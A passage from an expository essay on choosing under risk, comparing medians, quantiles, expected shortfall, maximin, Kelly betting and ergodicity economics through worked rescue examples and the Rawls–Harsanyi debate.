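| A | **40** | 0 | **40** | **40** |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 | 17 |

The one-in-a-million risk would lower A's expected shortfall by less than a thousandth of a life.

Expected shortfall approaches the guaranteed minimum as α approaches 0, and equals the expectation at α = 1. Like τ, α sets how cautious the coordinator is, but it leads to different choices. As τ rises, the best option changes from A to D, then to B and finally to C. With expected shortfall, A is best until α reaches 0.9375, and C is best after that. B and D are never best, because an option's expected shortfall is never higher than its expectation, and their expectations of 30 and 38 are below the 40 that A always saves.

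Expected shortfall belongs to the rank-dependent family, with a risk function that stays at zero up to 1 − α and then rises in a straight line. Unlike a quantile, it depends on the scale on which the chooser measures results, because it is an average, but it also takes into account the size of a disaster. Suppose an option saves 50 people with probability 0.995 and otherwise causes an accident that kills 10,000. Its 0.01-quantile is 50, which is better than A's 40, but its expected shortfall over the worst 1% is −4,975.

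A bank that must keep its 1% value-at-risk low can still hold investments with a 0.5% chance of an enormous loss. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, cited value-at-risk's failure to capture such losses in 2012, when it proposed replacing the measure in its rules on trading risk. In 2016 it replaced the 1% quantile with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of results. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost equal, with expected shortfall 2.34 standard deviations from the mean and the quantile 2.33, so the change matters mainly for banks whose possible losses are lopsided or have heavy tails.

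Maximising expected shortfall also leads to spreading risk. The median maximiser in the earlier sea crossing put all 100 passengers on one ship. Expected shortfall over the worst half of results is 20 survivors with one ship and 34 with two, so a coordinator who maximised it would split the passengers.

### Breaking ties with the next-worst case

Another repair keeps maximin and adds a tie-breaker. *Original position arguments* (De Coninck and Van De Putte, 2024) describes the *leximin* rule, in which the chooser compares the worst results first, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on. This seems to be what the coordinator needs when a one-in-a-million risk makes all four minimums 0.

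But the answer depends on what counts as the second-worst result. If the coordinator lists the distinct amounts possible under each option, the second-lowest is 40 for A, 50 for B, 1,000 for C and 10 for D. C wins, a strange result for a cautious rule. If the coordinator instead divides the possibilities into a million equally likely states, each option has at least one state in which nobody survives. The second-worst state still has no survivors for B and C, but 10 for D and 40 for A, so A wins. This version gives the expected answer only because counting equally likely states takes the probabilities into account again.

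Without probabilities, the leximin ranking can depend on how finely the chooser divides the world into states. Suppose one plan saves nobody in fog and five people in clear weather, while another saves seven people in fog and nobody in clear weather. Both have a minimum of 0, and leximin ranks the second plan higher because seven is more than five. Suppose the chooser now divides clear weather into calm and breezy, with the same results in each. The second plan then saves nobody in two states and the first in only one, so leximin ranks the first plan higher.

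### The worst case of what?

In the examples so far, the worst case is the worst outcome, but in Wald's own theory it is the least favourable hypothesis. A statistician who doesn't know which hypothesis is true has to choose a procedure for drawing conclusions from random samples. Following Wald's rule, the statistician finds each procedure's expected loss under the hypothesis least favourable to it, then chooses the procedure for which that loss is lowest. The expected loss is an average over the samples that might turn up.

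Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule generalises this combination. The chooser has a set 𝒞 of probability models and values each option f at

min over p in 𝒞 of E_p(u(f))

Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, explains the appeal of maximising the guaranteed minimum with an example associated with Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls. Another contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this, because black and white would both need a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Suppose instead that the chooser considers every probability of black between 0.3 and 0.7, and that winning is worth 1 and losing 0. The lowest expected utility of a bet on either colour is then 0.3 for the unknown urn and 0.5 for the known urn.

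Taking the minimum over models does not settle how to score an option within each model. Gilboa and Schmeidler use the expectation, which is why C can beat A on their rule even though C may save nobody. A chooser could instead use the median within each model and take the lowest one. C would then score 0 on any set that includes a model in which its chance of success is one half or less.

Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, discuss a case where the rule could be useful. They show twenty different probability distributions from the scientific literature, all by reputable groups, for climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. They advise against simply merging the distributions, because the underlying models share data and physical assumptions, so the estimates are not independent. Better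 weights would require a record of each model's success, but there is little relevant record for the economic effects of climate change, because the world has warmed only slightly since industrialisation. A planner who takes the minimum over models doesn't have to merge them, but still has to decide which ones to include.

That decision is hard to make on the evidence alone. If the chooser knows nothing about the unknown urn, the set might include every chance of black from 0 to 1. A bet on black would then be worth 0, less than the same bet on an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones. Hill notes that a chooser can avoid this by using a narrower set, such as 0.4 to 0.6, but it is unclear whether the narrower set expresses a belief about the urn or a greater tolerance for uncertainty. This matters for public decisions in which experts are supposed to supply the facts and society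 the values. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less cautious rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best expectations. If C's expectation lies somewhere between 20 and 200, a weight of 0.8 on the worst makes C worth 56, so it beats A. The weight makes some of the caution explicit, though the result still depends on the choice of set.

An opponent's moves are another source of worst cases. In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins 1 from Ben if the sides match, and Ben wins 1 from Anna if they differ. Whichever side Anna shows, Ben may show the other, so each pure move guarantees her only −1. If she instead shows heads with probability q, her expected payoff is 2q − 1 if Ben shows heads and 1 − 2q if he shows tails. The lower of these is highest at q = ½, where both are 0.

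Game theorists say that Anna can guarantee herself 0 by mixing evenly, but the guaranteed minimum of her actual payoff is still −1. No round has a payoff of 0, and she loses half the rounds on average. The 0 combines two readings of "maximise", because it is the *minimum* over Ben's moves of the *expectation* over Anna's own randomising. It also depends on Ben not seeing which side she has picked before he moves.

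Other combinations give the game a different value. If Anna cares about her median payoff, the most she can guarantee is −1, because she can't make her chance of winning higher than one half against every move. If she cares about her 0.75-quantile, she can guarantee 1 by mixing evenly. Ben can do the same, so both players can guarantee a 0.75-quantile of 1, even though one of them must lose. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 rules this out for expectations: in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the highest expectation a player can guarantee equals the lowest expectation the other player can limit them to.

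### Rawls and Harsanyi

The most famous dispute about maximin concerns justice. Rawls imagines people agreeing on the basic principles of their society in an *original position*, where none knows their own wealth, talents or place in society. He argues that they would choose much as maximin recommends, first protecting equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, then allowing inequalities only if these benefit the worst-off.

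Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and drawn a different conclusion. In his version, people assume that they have an equal chance, 1/n, of becoming any of the society's n members. If they maximise expected utility, they choose the society with the highest average utility.

Rawls doesn't recommend maximin as a general policy, but he gives three features of a situation that make it plausible: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin secures, and would find the possible results of the other options hard to accept. He thinks the original position has all three, because the parties know nothing about their chances and might otherwise agree to a society that denies them basic liberties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* adds that the choice is final and shapes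 all later choices. It also reports that Rawls came to think the lack of probabilities played only a minor part. On this view, the parties needn't dislike risk in general. Even someone who loves gambling has reason to choose cautiously, since a repressive society might not let them gamble.

Harsanyi replies that the parties cannot avoid assigning probabilities. Suppose someone can choose between a bet that pays 100 dollars if a candidate wins an election and a bet that pays 100 dollars if the candidate loses. Choosing the first bet implies a probability of at least one half for a win, and choosing the second implies at most one half. Harsanyi argues that following maximin likewise amounts to giving the worst case a probability of one, or nearly one, and that nothing could justify a party in being so confident of ending up as the worst-off person in society.

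Harsanyi's argument that maximin treats the worst case as nearly certain is weak, because different bets can have incompatible worst cases. If you can bet for or against a candidate, the worst cases are that the candidate loses and that the candidate wins. A maximin chooser would have to treat both as nearly certain, which no single set of probabilities allows. Ellsberg's urns raise a similar difficulty, because people who prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins, are not acting on a single probability of drawing black from the other urn. Harsanyi can answer that they violate axioms any rational person should accept, but whether to accept those axioms is part of the dispute.

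Harsanyi's other main argument is stronger. He holds that maximin is reasonable only when it leads to nearly the same choices as maximising expected utility. Rawls's second and third features do seem to describe a utility function that is steep below the secure minimum and almost flat above it. Suppose an intolerable society has a utility of 0, the secure minimum 1 and the best possible society 1.01. Someone who maximises expected utility will refuse to gamble the secure minimum on the best society if the chance of the intolerable one is above about 1%. Maximin leads to a different choice only when the chance is lower than that, and the case for it then depends on whether the parties could know that the chance was so low.

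Rawls himself gives a case in which maximin fails. One option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. For every n above 0, maximin selects the second. With n = 1,000, the chooser gives up a possible 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001, and Rawls agrees that this choice becomes irrational when n is large enough. He answers that real societies don't face such choices, because the other principles of justice and a competitive economy restrict what is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that choosing 1/n would still be rational if the chooser needed that amount to survive. That is true, but an expected-utility maximiser who gave enough weight to survival would make the same choice.

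Harsanyi also attacks the principle that results from maximin. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Giving priority to the worse-off patient means treating the one with cancer, which Harsanyi finds unacceptable. Rawls answered that maximin was meant for the basic institutions of a society, not for such small-scale decisions. Harsanyi responded that the same problem arises on a larger scale, since a health service has to decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill.

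Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separates two uses of maximin that people in the dispute tend to confuse. As a principle of fairness, maximin takes the minimum over *people*, while as a rule for uncertain choices it takes the minimum over possible *results*. Rawls calls these "two very different things" and offers reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. Someone could therefore give priority to the worst-off people in society and still maximise an expectation, or a quantile other than the minimum, when choosing between risky policies for helping them. The Chicago flight example counts against maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and the antibiotic example counts against it as a principle of fairness.

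A worst-case rule is easiest to justify when the chooser faces an opponent who can see the chooser's plan and gains from the chooser's losses, because the worst case is then also the likely one. Nature is not such an opponent, and Rawls notes that the circumstances in his own table don't depend on what the person decides. Without such an opponent, justifying the rule requires a credible list of scenarios and a guaranteed minimum good enough that further gains matter little.

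Harsanyi also accepts maximin as an approximation. Finding the income tax that maximises average utility requires detailed assumptions about how much different people benefit from money, but a maximin calculation requires far fewer. If the maximin calculation gives a top tax rate of 50%, Harsanyi says, a utilitarian can conclude that the best rate is at most 50%, and probably a little lower.

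## Does repetition make the readings agree?

So far the coordinator has faced a single rescue. Over many rescues, a coordinator who maximises the median total should choose as an expectation maximiser does under some conditions, but assuming so is badly wrong under others. The argument for agreement is that luck tends to even out, so whoever takes the option with the highest average every time will almost certainly do best in the long run. People often defend the expectation on this ground.

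### Adding up many rescues

Suppose the coordinator will face n independent rescues and must choose either A every time or C every time. Choosing A every time saves 40n people for certain. Each attempt at C saves 1,000 people with probability 0.1 and no one otherwise. The chance that every attempt at C fails is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.531 for six rescues and 0.478 for seven. C's median total is 0 for six rescues and 1,000 for seven, so a median maximiser chooses A for up to six rescues and C for seven or more.

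| Rescues | A's total | C's mean | C's median | C's 0.25-quantile | C's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 240 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 280 | 700 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 560 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

More cautious choosers need more rescues before they prefer C. At τ = 0.25 the coordinator first prefers C at 14 rescues (and goes back to A at exactly 26, because C's total moves in steps of 1,000). At τ = 0.01 the coordinator first prefers C at 97. Someone who maximises the guaranteed minimum never switches, because the attempts could all fail, however many there are.

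The *law of large numbers* explains the pattern. With enough independent attempts, the average number saved per attempt is almost certain to be close to the expectation, 100. The standard deviation of C's total is 300√n, which grows more slowly than its mean, 100n. Since a median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, C must have the higher median once 100n − 300√n exceeds 40n, which happens when n is above 25. For other quantiles, the corresponding bound guarantees a switch once

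n > 25(1 − τ)/τ

The real switches come sooner, but the formula makes clear why no number of rescues is enough when τ is 0.

### Where the long run gives no help

The argument fails if the attempts succeed or fail together. Suppose C depends on a new lifting device, and there is a 0.1 chance that the design works. C then saves either 1,000n people or nobody, so its median is 0 for every n. In a similar case from Carlsmith, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people depends on certain digits of pi. Someone who never learned the result could take that gamble forever and save no one. Failures can also be correlated across people. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth and everyone joins the effort to stop it, there is still a 95% chance that the whole effort is irrelevant.

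The stakes also have to be similar in size. If the numbers in both options doubled with each rescue, C's total could exceed A's only if C succeeded at least once in the last five attempts. The chance of that is 41%, so a median maximiser would stay with A no matter how many rescues there were.

Even when all the conditions hold, the law does not apply to a choice that someone makes only once. For this reason, Carlsmith rejects the long-run argument for expected utility, while still defending expected utility, and gives the example of careers, which people can change only a few times. The table gives a median maximiser a reason to take C in a long series of rescues, but not today if there will never be another rescue.

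### One policy for a whole life

Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, proposes treating a whole life as a single choice. The chooser compares *policies*, which are plans for what to do in every situation, and adopts the one with the best median result. Armstrong argues that a life contains so many choices of similar size that the chooser would usually act like an expectation maximiser. The chooser would still refuse Pascal's mugging, unless they expected an enormous number of independent muggers.

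His test case is wearing a seat belt. Suppose each car journey without one carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and buckling up takes trivial effort. Someone who makes 400,000 journeys and never buckles up has a 33% chance of dying in a crash. In the median life there is no crash, so buckling up would be wasted effort, and the median maximiser never wears a seat belt.

Armstrong agrees that this is ridiculous, but blames it on considering seat belts alone. People also cross roads, walk near ledges and decide whether to smoke. With two million such choices, someone who took no precautions would have an 86% chance of dying from one of them. The median maximiser now takes precautions in about 1.3 million cases, just enough to make survival more likely than not. Armstrong admits that this still leaves an almost 50% risk of death. He replies that injuries are more common than deaths, so a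 person who wants the median life to be free of injury has to be far more careful, which also reduces the risk of death.

AlexMennen, a commenter on the post, objects that the median maximiser has no protection against bad outcomes beyond the side effect. If two policies are identical except that one carries a 49% chance of a light injury and the other a 49% chance of death, the median maximiser is indifferent between them. Nothing that happens in the worse half of possible lives affects the median, so a policy could even drop all precautions after the first injury.

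AlexMennen's more ordinary example is house insurance, which is worth nothing to a median maximiser if a fire puts the owner in the worse half of outcomes with or without a payout. Armstrong answers that the owner should consider all their financial decisions together. AlexMennen grants that this helps if it makes the final result very uncertain, because even an unlikely loss then shifts the median. Suppose the owner's lifetime savings follow a bell curve around $500,000, and there is a 5% chance of a fire that would destroy $300,000. The expected loss is $15,000. If the standard deviation of savings is $100,000, the risk of fire lowers the median by only about $6,600, which is the most a median maximiser would pay for full cover. If the standard deviation is $300,000, they would pay up to about $13,100. The median maximiser therefore still undervalues protection against losses that are large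 compared with the other uncertainties, and these are the losses people most want to insure.

Armstrong's best evidence is a series of n independent bets. Each costs q pounds and pays one pound with probability p, and the chooser decides how many to take. Armstrong calculates that the median maximiser's expected winnings fall short of the best possible by less than one pound, however large n is. Choosing C over A has the same form, since it gives up 40 lives for a 0.1 chance of 1,000. If the coordinator can mix A and C over ten rescues, the best median comes from taking C seven times and A three times. This gives a median of 1,120 and an expectation of 820, while taking C every time gives 1,000 for both. By Armstrong's calculation, the shortfall in expectation would stay below 1,000 lives even over a million rescues.

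AlexMennen replies that real decisions interact instead of adding up, and that the rule rejects the mugger's offer for the wrong reason. Paying the mugger and wearing a seat belt on a single trip both mean giving up a little for a small chance of something important. Because the rule treats them alike, it can't be rejecting the offer because of anything specific to muggings. Armstrong suggests including choices that a person only imagines facing, which would move the median closer to the mean. But including enough of them to fix the seat-belt decision may also lead the person to pay the mugger.

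### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

Repetition may not change an expected-utility maximiser's choice, even when it makes a gain almost certain. In his 1963 article *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss, to win 200 dollars or lose 100. One declined because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take a hundred such bets. Together, a hundred bets have an expected gain of 5,000 dollars and less than a one in a thousand chance of losing money overall.

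Samuelson proved that this pair of answers is inconsistent for an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series could lead to. The proof works backwards. Whatever the first 99 tosses bring, adding the last one lowers expected utility, so 100 tosses are worse than 99. By the same reasoning 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. With W for the person's wealth and Sₙ for the total gain from n tosses:

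E(u(W + Sₙ)) < E(u(W + Sₙ₋₁)) < … < u(W)

Suppose a person's utility is −2^(−x/100), where x is the gain in dollars. This person finds one toss as bad as losing 17 dollars for certain, and a hundred tosses as bad as losing about 1,700. Over a hundred tosses, the chance of a large loss is tiny, but the loss would be so painful that it outweighs a nearly certain gain. Samuelson's *fallacy of large numbers* is to infer from the small chance of a loss that the risk has gone away.

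The colleague's answers fit those of a quantile maximiser. Someone who maximises the 0.25-quantile of total winnings refuses one toss or two but accepts a hundred, as the colleague did. But he told Samuelson that he wanted to maximise expected utility. Samuelson adds that a person who minimises the largest possible loss would never take the series, because that loss grows with every toss.

Samuelson also considers choosing whichever option is more likely to leave the person better off, and shows that this rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose X gains 1 dollar with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses 10, Y changes nothing, and Z loses 1 dollar with probability 0.51 and otherwise gains 10. X beats Y 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 51% of the time. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X 74% of the time. Ranking by median can't produce such a circle, because each option has a single median,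 whatever it is compared with (1, 0 and −1 here).

How widely the theorem applies depends on its condition about wealth. A person might value each dollar lost below their present wealth at two and a half times a dollar gained. One toss is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, but two tosses are worth +25, because a win and a loss together still leave a gain. This person refuses one toss and accepts two without violating expected utility theory. Ross (1999) argues in *Adding Risks* that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with the theory and quite usual.

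Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds the opposite for a standard class of utility functions, under which people become less cautious about a given bet as they get richer. With one such function, a person needs 401 dollars to accept a single toss of Samuelson's coin and 1,103 dollars to accept eleven. Much of that increase comes from the danger of losing almost everything, since eleven losses would cost 1,100 dollars.

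Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked to divide the bet instead of multiplying it. A hundred tosses that each win 2 dollars or lose 1 have the same expected gain as the original toss, 50 dollars, but a tenth of its standard deviation. The person with the utility function above, who would pay 17 dollars to avoid the original bet, values the divided one at about 49 dollars. An insurer likewise reduces each owner's risk by sharing its ships among more owners, not simply by insuring more ships.

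### When results multiply

The mean and the median can diverge sharply over repeated rounds when gains and losses multiply instead of adding up. The physicist Ole Peters uses a gamble in which a fair coin increases a person's wealth by 50% or reduces it by 40%. Mean wealth grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round.

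After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the starting wealth. The median, with 50 wins and 50 losses, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the starting wealth. Only 14% of players are ahead, and about 1% have reached the mean. If players instead staked a fixed 100 dollars each round, to win 50 or lose 40, the mean and median gains after 100 rounds would both be 500 dollars. So repetition makes the readings agree when results add up, but can make them diverge when results multiply.

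The law of large numbers still holds here, but for the logarithm of wealth, since multiplying wealth means adding to its logarithm. Quantiles give the same answer on either scale, so the median of wealth follows the average logarithm. Its long-run growth factor per round is the *geometric mean*, the product of the possible factors, each raised to the power of its probability:

1.5^0.5 × 0.6^0.5 ≈ 0.949

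The expectation depends on the scale, and on the scale of dollars a few enormous fortunes dominate it.

### The Kelly rule

A player who can choose how much to bet need not lose. If the player stakes a fraction f of their wealth each round, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − 0.4f. Under John Kelly's 1956 rule, the player chooses the f that maximises the geometric mean of these factors, or equivalently the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives f = 0.25 here.

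| Share of wealth staked | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A quarter (Kelly) | 3.5 | 1.86 | 69% |
| A half | 11.8 | 1 | 46% |
| All | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |

An expectation maximiser stakes everything in every round, while someone who maximises the guaranteed minimum stakes nothing. The Kelly rule gives the highest median in the table, and *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune* (Ethier, 2004) shows that this holds generally. Maximising a lower quantile requires smaller stakes than the Kelly rule in a short series, but the difference shrinks with repetition. At τ = 0.25, the best fixed share is 11.5% for 100 rounds and about 23% for 10,000. Breiman showed in 1961 that the Kelly rule is also best in the long run for reaching a distant target quickly.

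These comparisons assume that the player stakes the same share of their wealth every round. Someone who cares only about the median can do better by varying the share. Over two rounds, the Kelly rule gives a median final wealth of 1.0125 times the starting wealth. A player who instead stakes 5/11 of their wealth in the first round, then stops after a win or stakes everything after a loss, has a 75% chance of finishing with 1.227 times the starting wealth. This strategy is a form of chasing losses, and it carries a one-in-four chance of losing about half of the player's wealth.

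Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing*, lists maximising the median as one of the Kelly rule's good properties and making very large bets on favourable short-term opportunities as one of its bad ones. Samuelson objected that only people with logarithmic utility of wealth should maximise the geometric mean, a point he repeated in *The backward art of investing money*. Everyone else who maximises expected utility may reasonably stake more or less, even knowing that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly overtake them.

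### Ergodicity economics and its critics

Peters uses the coin gamble to argue for a more radical view, that individual decisions should usually follow the growth rate over time. He and his colleagues call this approach *ergodicity economics*. A process is *ergodic* if averaging over many parallel copies gives the same result as averaging over a long time in one copy. The coin gamble is not ergodic, since mean wealth over the copies rises while wealth in almost every copy eventually falls. Peters argues that the growth rate matters more to an individual because a person lives through only one history and can't collect the winnings of imaginary copies.

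Insurance is his main application. In expected money, one party's gain from a contract is the other's loss, so it is puzzling that both sign. Suppose someone has a 5% chance of losing 95% of their wealth. The expected loss is 4.75%, but paying up to 13.9% of their wealth for full cover would raise the geometric mean of their final wealth. An equally rich insurer with no other risks raises its own geometric mean by charging any fee above about 10.4%. At a fee of 12%, both parties' wealth therefore grows faster, although the buyer loses expected money.

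Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, including those of choices that a person makes once, and doesn't require anyone to receive the average. The insurance puzzle isn't a problem for the theory either, because a buyer with a concave utility function would also pay more than the expected loss. Peters states in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that his criterion is mathematically equivalent to logarithmic utility in such cases. He adds an explanation of why the logarithm suits wealth that multiplies. He also claims that a different function suits wealth that adds up.

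Doctor and colleagues also give a case in which choosing by growth rate is absurd. A person with 10,000 dollars faces three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 each time. Process B multiplies it by ten with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare disaster is so large on a logarithmic scale. But A leaves the person with less than a cent, while B yields 10 million dollars with a probability above 99.9%.

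With three rounds, a median maximiser takes B. It would switch to A only at about 6,900 rounds, when at least one disaster becomes more likely than not. Three rounds are far too few for the growth rate to describe the typical outcome.

In a comment on *Meetup Notes*, which reports on a couple of Seattle meetups about Peters's work, one reader explains that the Kelly bettor differs from the expectation maximiser in disregarding the rare histories with enormous winnings, as the median does. A longer horizon alone doesn't change the advice, because someone who maximises expected money after 100 rounds stakes everything each time, just as they would with one round to go. The commenter therefore proposes the median as a generalisation of the Kelly rule, but wouldn't want to follow it in a one-off choice with a 40% risk of death. The fairest reading of the dispute seems to be that the coin gamble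 is a good argument against maximising expected *money*, but not against maximising expected utility.

### One choice or all of them?

Much of this depends on whether utility applies to each round's result or to the final payment. In an experiment by Meder and colleagues, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants made hundreds of choices between gambles. Their choices fitted a nearly linear utility when gains and losses added up, and a nearly logarithmic one when they multiplied, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version, object that the analysis applied utility to each round as if participants received its result. They argue that it should have applied utility to the final payment, which was all that participants received and was based on ten rounds drawn at random.

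The disagreement is about *scope*, the range of choices whose combined result the chooser wants to make large. Scope makes no difference to an expectation maximiser if the quantity adds up across choices and one choice doesn't affect the options in the next. The expectation of a total is the sum of the separate expectations, so choosing the option with the highest expectation in each rescue also gives the highest expected total.

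A median maximiser has no such freedom. Suppose a rescue service has six independent rescues a year. If it maximises the median for each year, it takes A every time and saves 2,400 people in ten years. If it considers the decade as a whole, it prefers C, whose median over 60 rescues is 6,000. The same problem arises when several people choose. Seven coordinators with one rescue each would all take A to maximise their own medians, while a director who wanted the highest median for the seven together would tell them all to take C. (The philosopher Johanna Thoma raises this issue about machines, whose designers oversee many uses while each user sees one.)

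The probabilities don't determine which scope is right. A commenter on *Meetup Notes* observes that a single decision can belong to many different imagined series, and nothing in the decision itself determines which one to use. The longest series isn't always the relevant one, either. Doctor and colleagues point out that people spend money throughout their lives, so someone who will need it while raising children has reason to care about more than their final wealth. An instruction to maximise the median number of lives saved is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it applies to each rescue, each year or the service's whole history.

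## Can each reading be followed through a sequence of decisions?

Settling the scope leaves some questions open, because news can arrive between decisions. Suppose the coordinator wants to maximise the median number of people saved over one whole mission. There is a 40% chance that a storm forces the crew to turn back without saving anyone. If the crew gets through, the coordinator chooses between saving 10 people for certain and a 55% chance of saving 20.

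Before departure, the coordinator compares two plans for what to do if the crew gets through. Planning to take the sure ten gives a 0.6 chance of saving ten people, so the median is 10. Planning to gamble gives a 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 chance of saving 20, so the median is 0. A median maximiser therefore plans to take the sure ten. But once the crew arrives, the storm is no longer a risk, so the gamble has a 55% chance of success and a median of 20. The same rule now leads the coordinator to gamble, even though the only new information is that the crew got through, which the plan already assumed.

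The table shows how other readings rank the same two plans. Bold type marks the higher value in each pair.

| What the coordinator maximises | Before departure: sure ten | Before departure: gamble | On arrival: sure ten | On arrival: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 6 | **6.6** | 10 | **11** |
| Median | **10** | 0 | 10 | **20** |
| Expected shortfall over the worst 92% | **5.65** | 5.43 | 10 | **10.22** |
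| Guaranteed minimum | 0 | 0 | **10** | 0 |

The expectation never produces a reversal, because of the *law of iterated expectations*:

E(X) = E(E(X | news))

The expectation before the news is the average of the expectations after it. Here the storm multiplies both values by 0.6, so their order stays the same. The same holds for the expectation of any utility of the final total. The guaranteed minimum behaves similarly, because a plan's minimum before the news is the lowest of its minimums after each possible piece of news. It can leave two plans tied before the news, as it does here, but it never reverses a strict preference.

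No such law holds for quantiles. In *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, de Castro and Galvao (2018) prove that one option can have at least as high a quantile as another after every possible piece of news, yet a lower quantile before the news arrives. Suppose the gamble plan would also save one person if the storm came. The gamble would then have the higher median whatever the weather, but before departure its median would be 1 and the sure ten's would be 10.

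The reversal makes more sense if we think of τ as an allowance for falling short. A median maximiser tolerates a chance of up to one half, and the storm uses up 0.4 of it. If an early failure has probability p, and p is less than τ, then the quantile level that matches the original plan after the failure has not happened is

τ′ = (τ − p)/(1 − p)

In the example, τ′ = 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. On arrival, the 1/6-quantile is 10 for the sure option and 0 for the gamble, so a coordinator who maximised it would keep to the plan. The coordinator who switches has reset the quantile level to one half.

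### Ways to avoid the reversal

The coordinator could commit to the plan, for example by giving the crew binding orders. Armstrong's proposal to choose a policy for a whole life requires this kind of commitment. Committing achieves a median of 10, the best available, and the coordinator can remember the plan as a target. Before departure, the coordinator finds the highest target that some plan has a better than even chance of reaching, which is ten people. On arrival, the coordinator keeps that target and takes the option most likely to reach it, which is the sure ten. Maximising the chance of reaching a fixed target is a form of maximising expected utility, so it causes no reversal.

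Commitment makes the choice depend on a danger that has already passed. A second coordinator who faced the same two options on arrival, but had never risked a storm, would take the gamble. A defender of commitment can say that the two coordinators are carrying out different plans. A critic will reply that they can affect only what happens from now on, and that their situations are identical in that respect.

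A coordinator who can't commit could instead foresee their later choice. They know they would gamble on arrival, so they treat the mission as having a median of 0. If another mission would save five people for certain, they choose that one, even though the first would have a median of 10 if they could trust themselves to take the sure ten. They would even give something up to have the option to gamble removed.

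de Castro and Galvao change the objective instead. In their *recursive* model, the chooser applies the quantile afresh at each step:

Vₜ = uₜ + β Q_τ(Vₜ₊₁ | news so far)

Here Vₜ is the value of a plan at time t, uₜ is the utility of the current period, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This is the usual formula for expected utility over time with a quantile in place of the expectation. A chooser who uses it has no reason to depart from a plan, and the usual methods for solving such problems still apply.

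If we ignore discounting, the mission is worth 20 on arrival, because the coordinator will gamble. Before departure, it is a 0.6 chance of something worth 20, whose median is also 20. The coordinator plans to gamble and does so. But the plan saves nobody with probability 0.67, so its actual median is 0. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025) notes that nested quantiles do not reduce to a single quantile as nested expectations reduce to a single expectation.

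The two objectives can differ enormously, in either direction. If a prize depends on passing ten stages in turn, each with a 55% chance, the recursive median is the whole prize, although the chance of winning it is about one in 400. The median maximiser who traded tickets with the devil stopped after 692 trades. If each trade added a separate draw, with the results announced one by one, a recursive median maximiser would accept all 50,000, because every draw has a 99.9% chance of success. With repeated rescues, the recursive median is the lower of the two. A hundred attempts at option C have a median total of 10,000 lives, but their recursive median is 0, because each attempt will probably fail. A recursive median maximiser therefore never switches from A to C, however many rescues lie ahead.

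Economists are interested in the recursive quantile model for a different reason. It separates how much risk people will take from how willing they are to move spending from one period to another. In the standard theory with a common form of utility, one parameter sets both. In the quantile model, τ controls the first and the curvature of utility controls the second. de Castro and colleagues use this to work out how saving responds separately to caution, impatience and interest rates. This is a good reason to use the model to describe saving, but it doesn't give a coordinator who cares about the median total any reason to adopt it.

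### Can others exploit the reversal?

A well-known argument holds that reversals like the coordinator's are costly, because other people can profit from them. Suppose the amounts are dollars, and a median maximiser holds a ticket for the gamble. It pays nothing with probability 0.4, and otherwise gives a 55% chance of 20 dollars. A trader makes two offers:

- Before the first draw, the trader offers to replace the 55% chance with a sure 10 dollars, for a fee of 1 dollar. The median rises from 0 to 9, so the chooser accepts.
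- If the first draw succeeds, the trader offers to change the ticket back for another dollar. The median rises from 9 to 18, so the chooser accepts again.

The chooser now has the original ticket but is 2 dollars poorer. If the first draw had failed, they would have won nothing and lost 1 dollar. Either way, they would have done better to refuse both trades.

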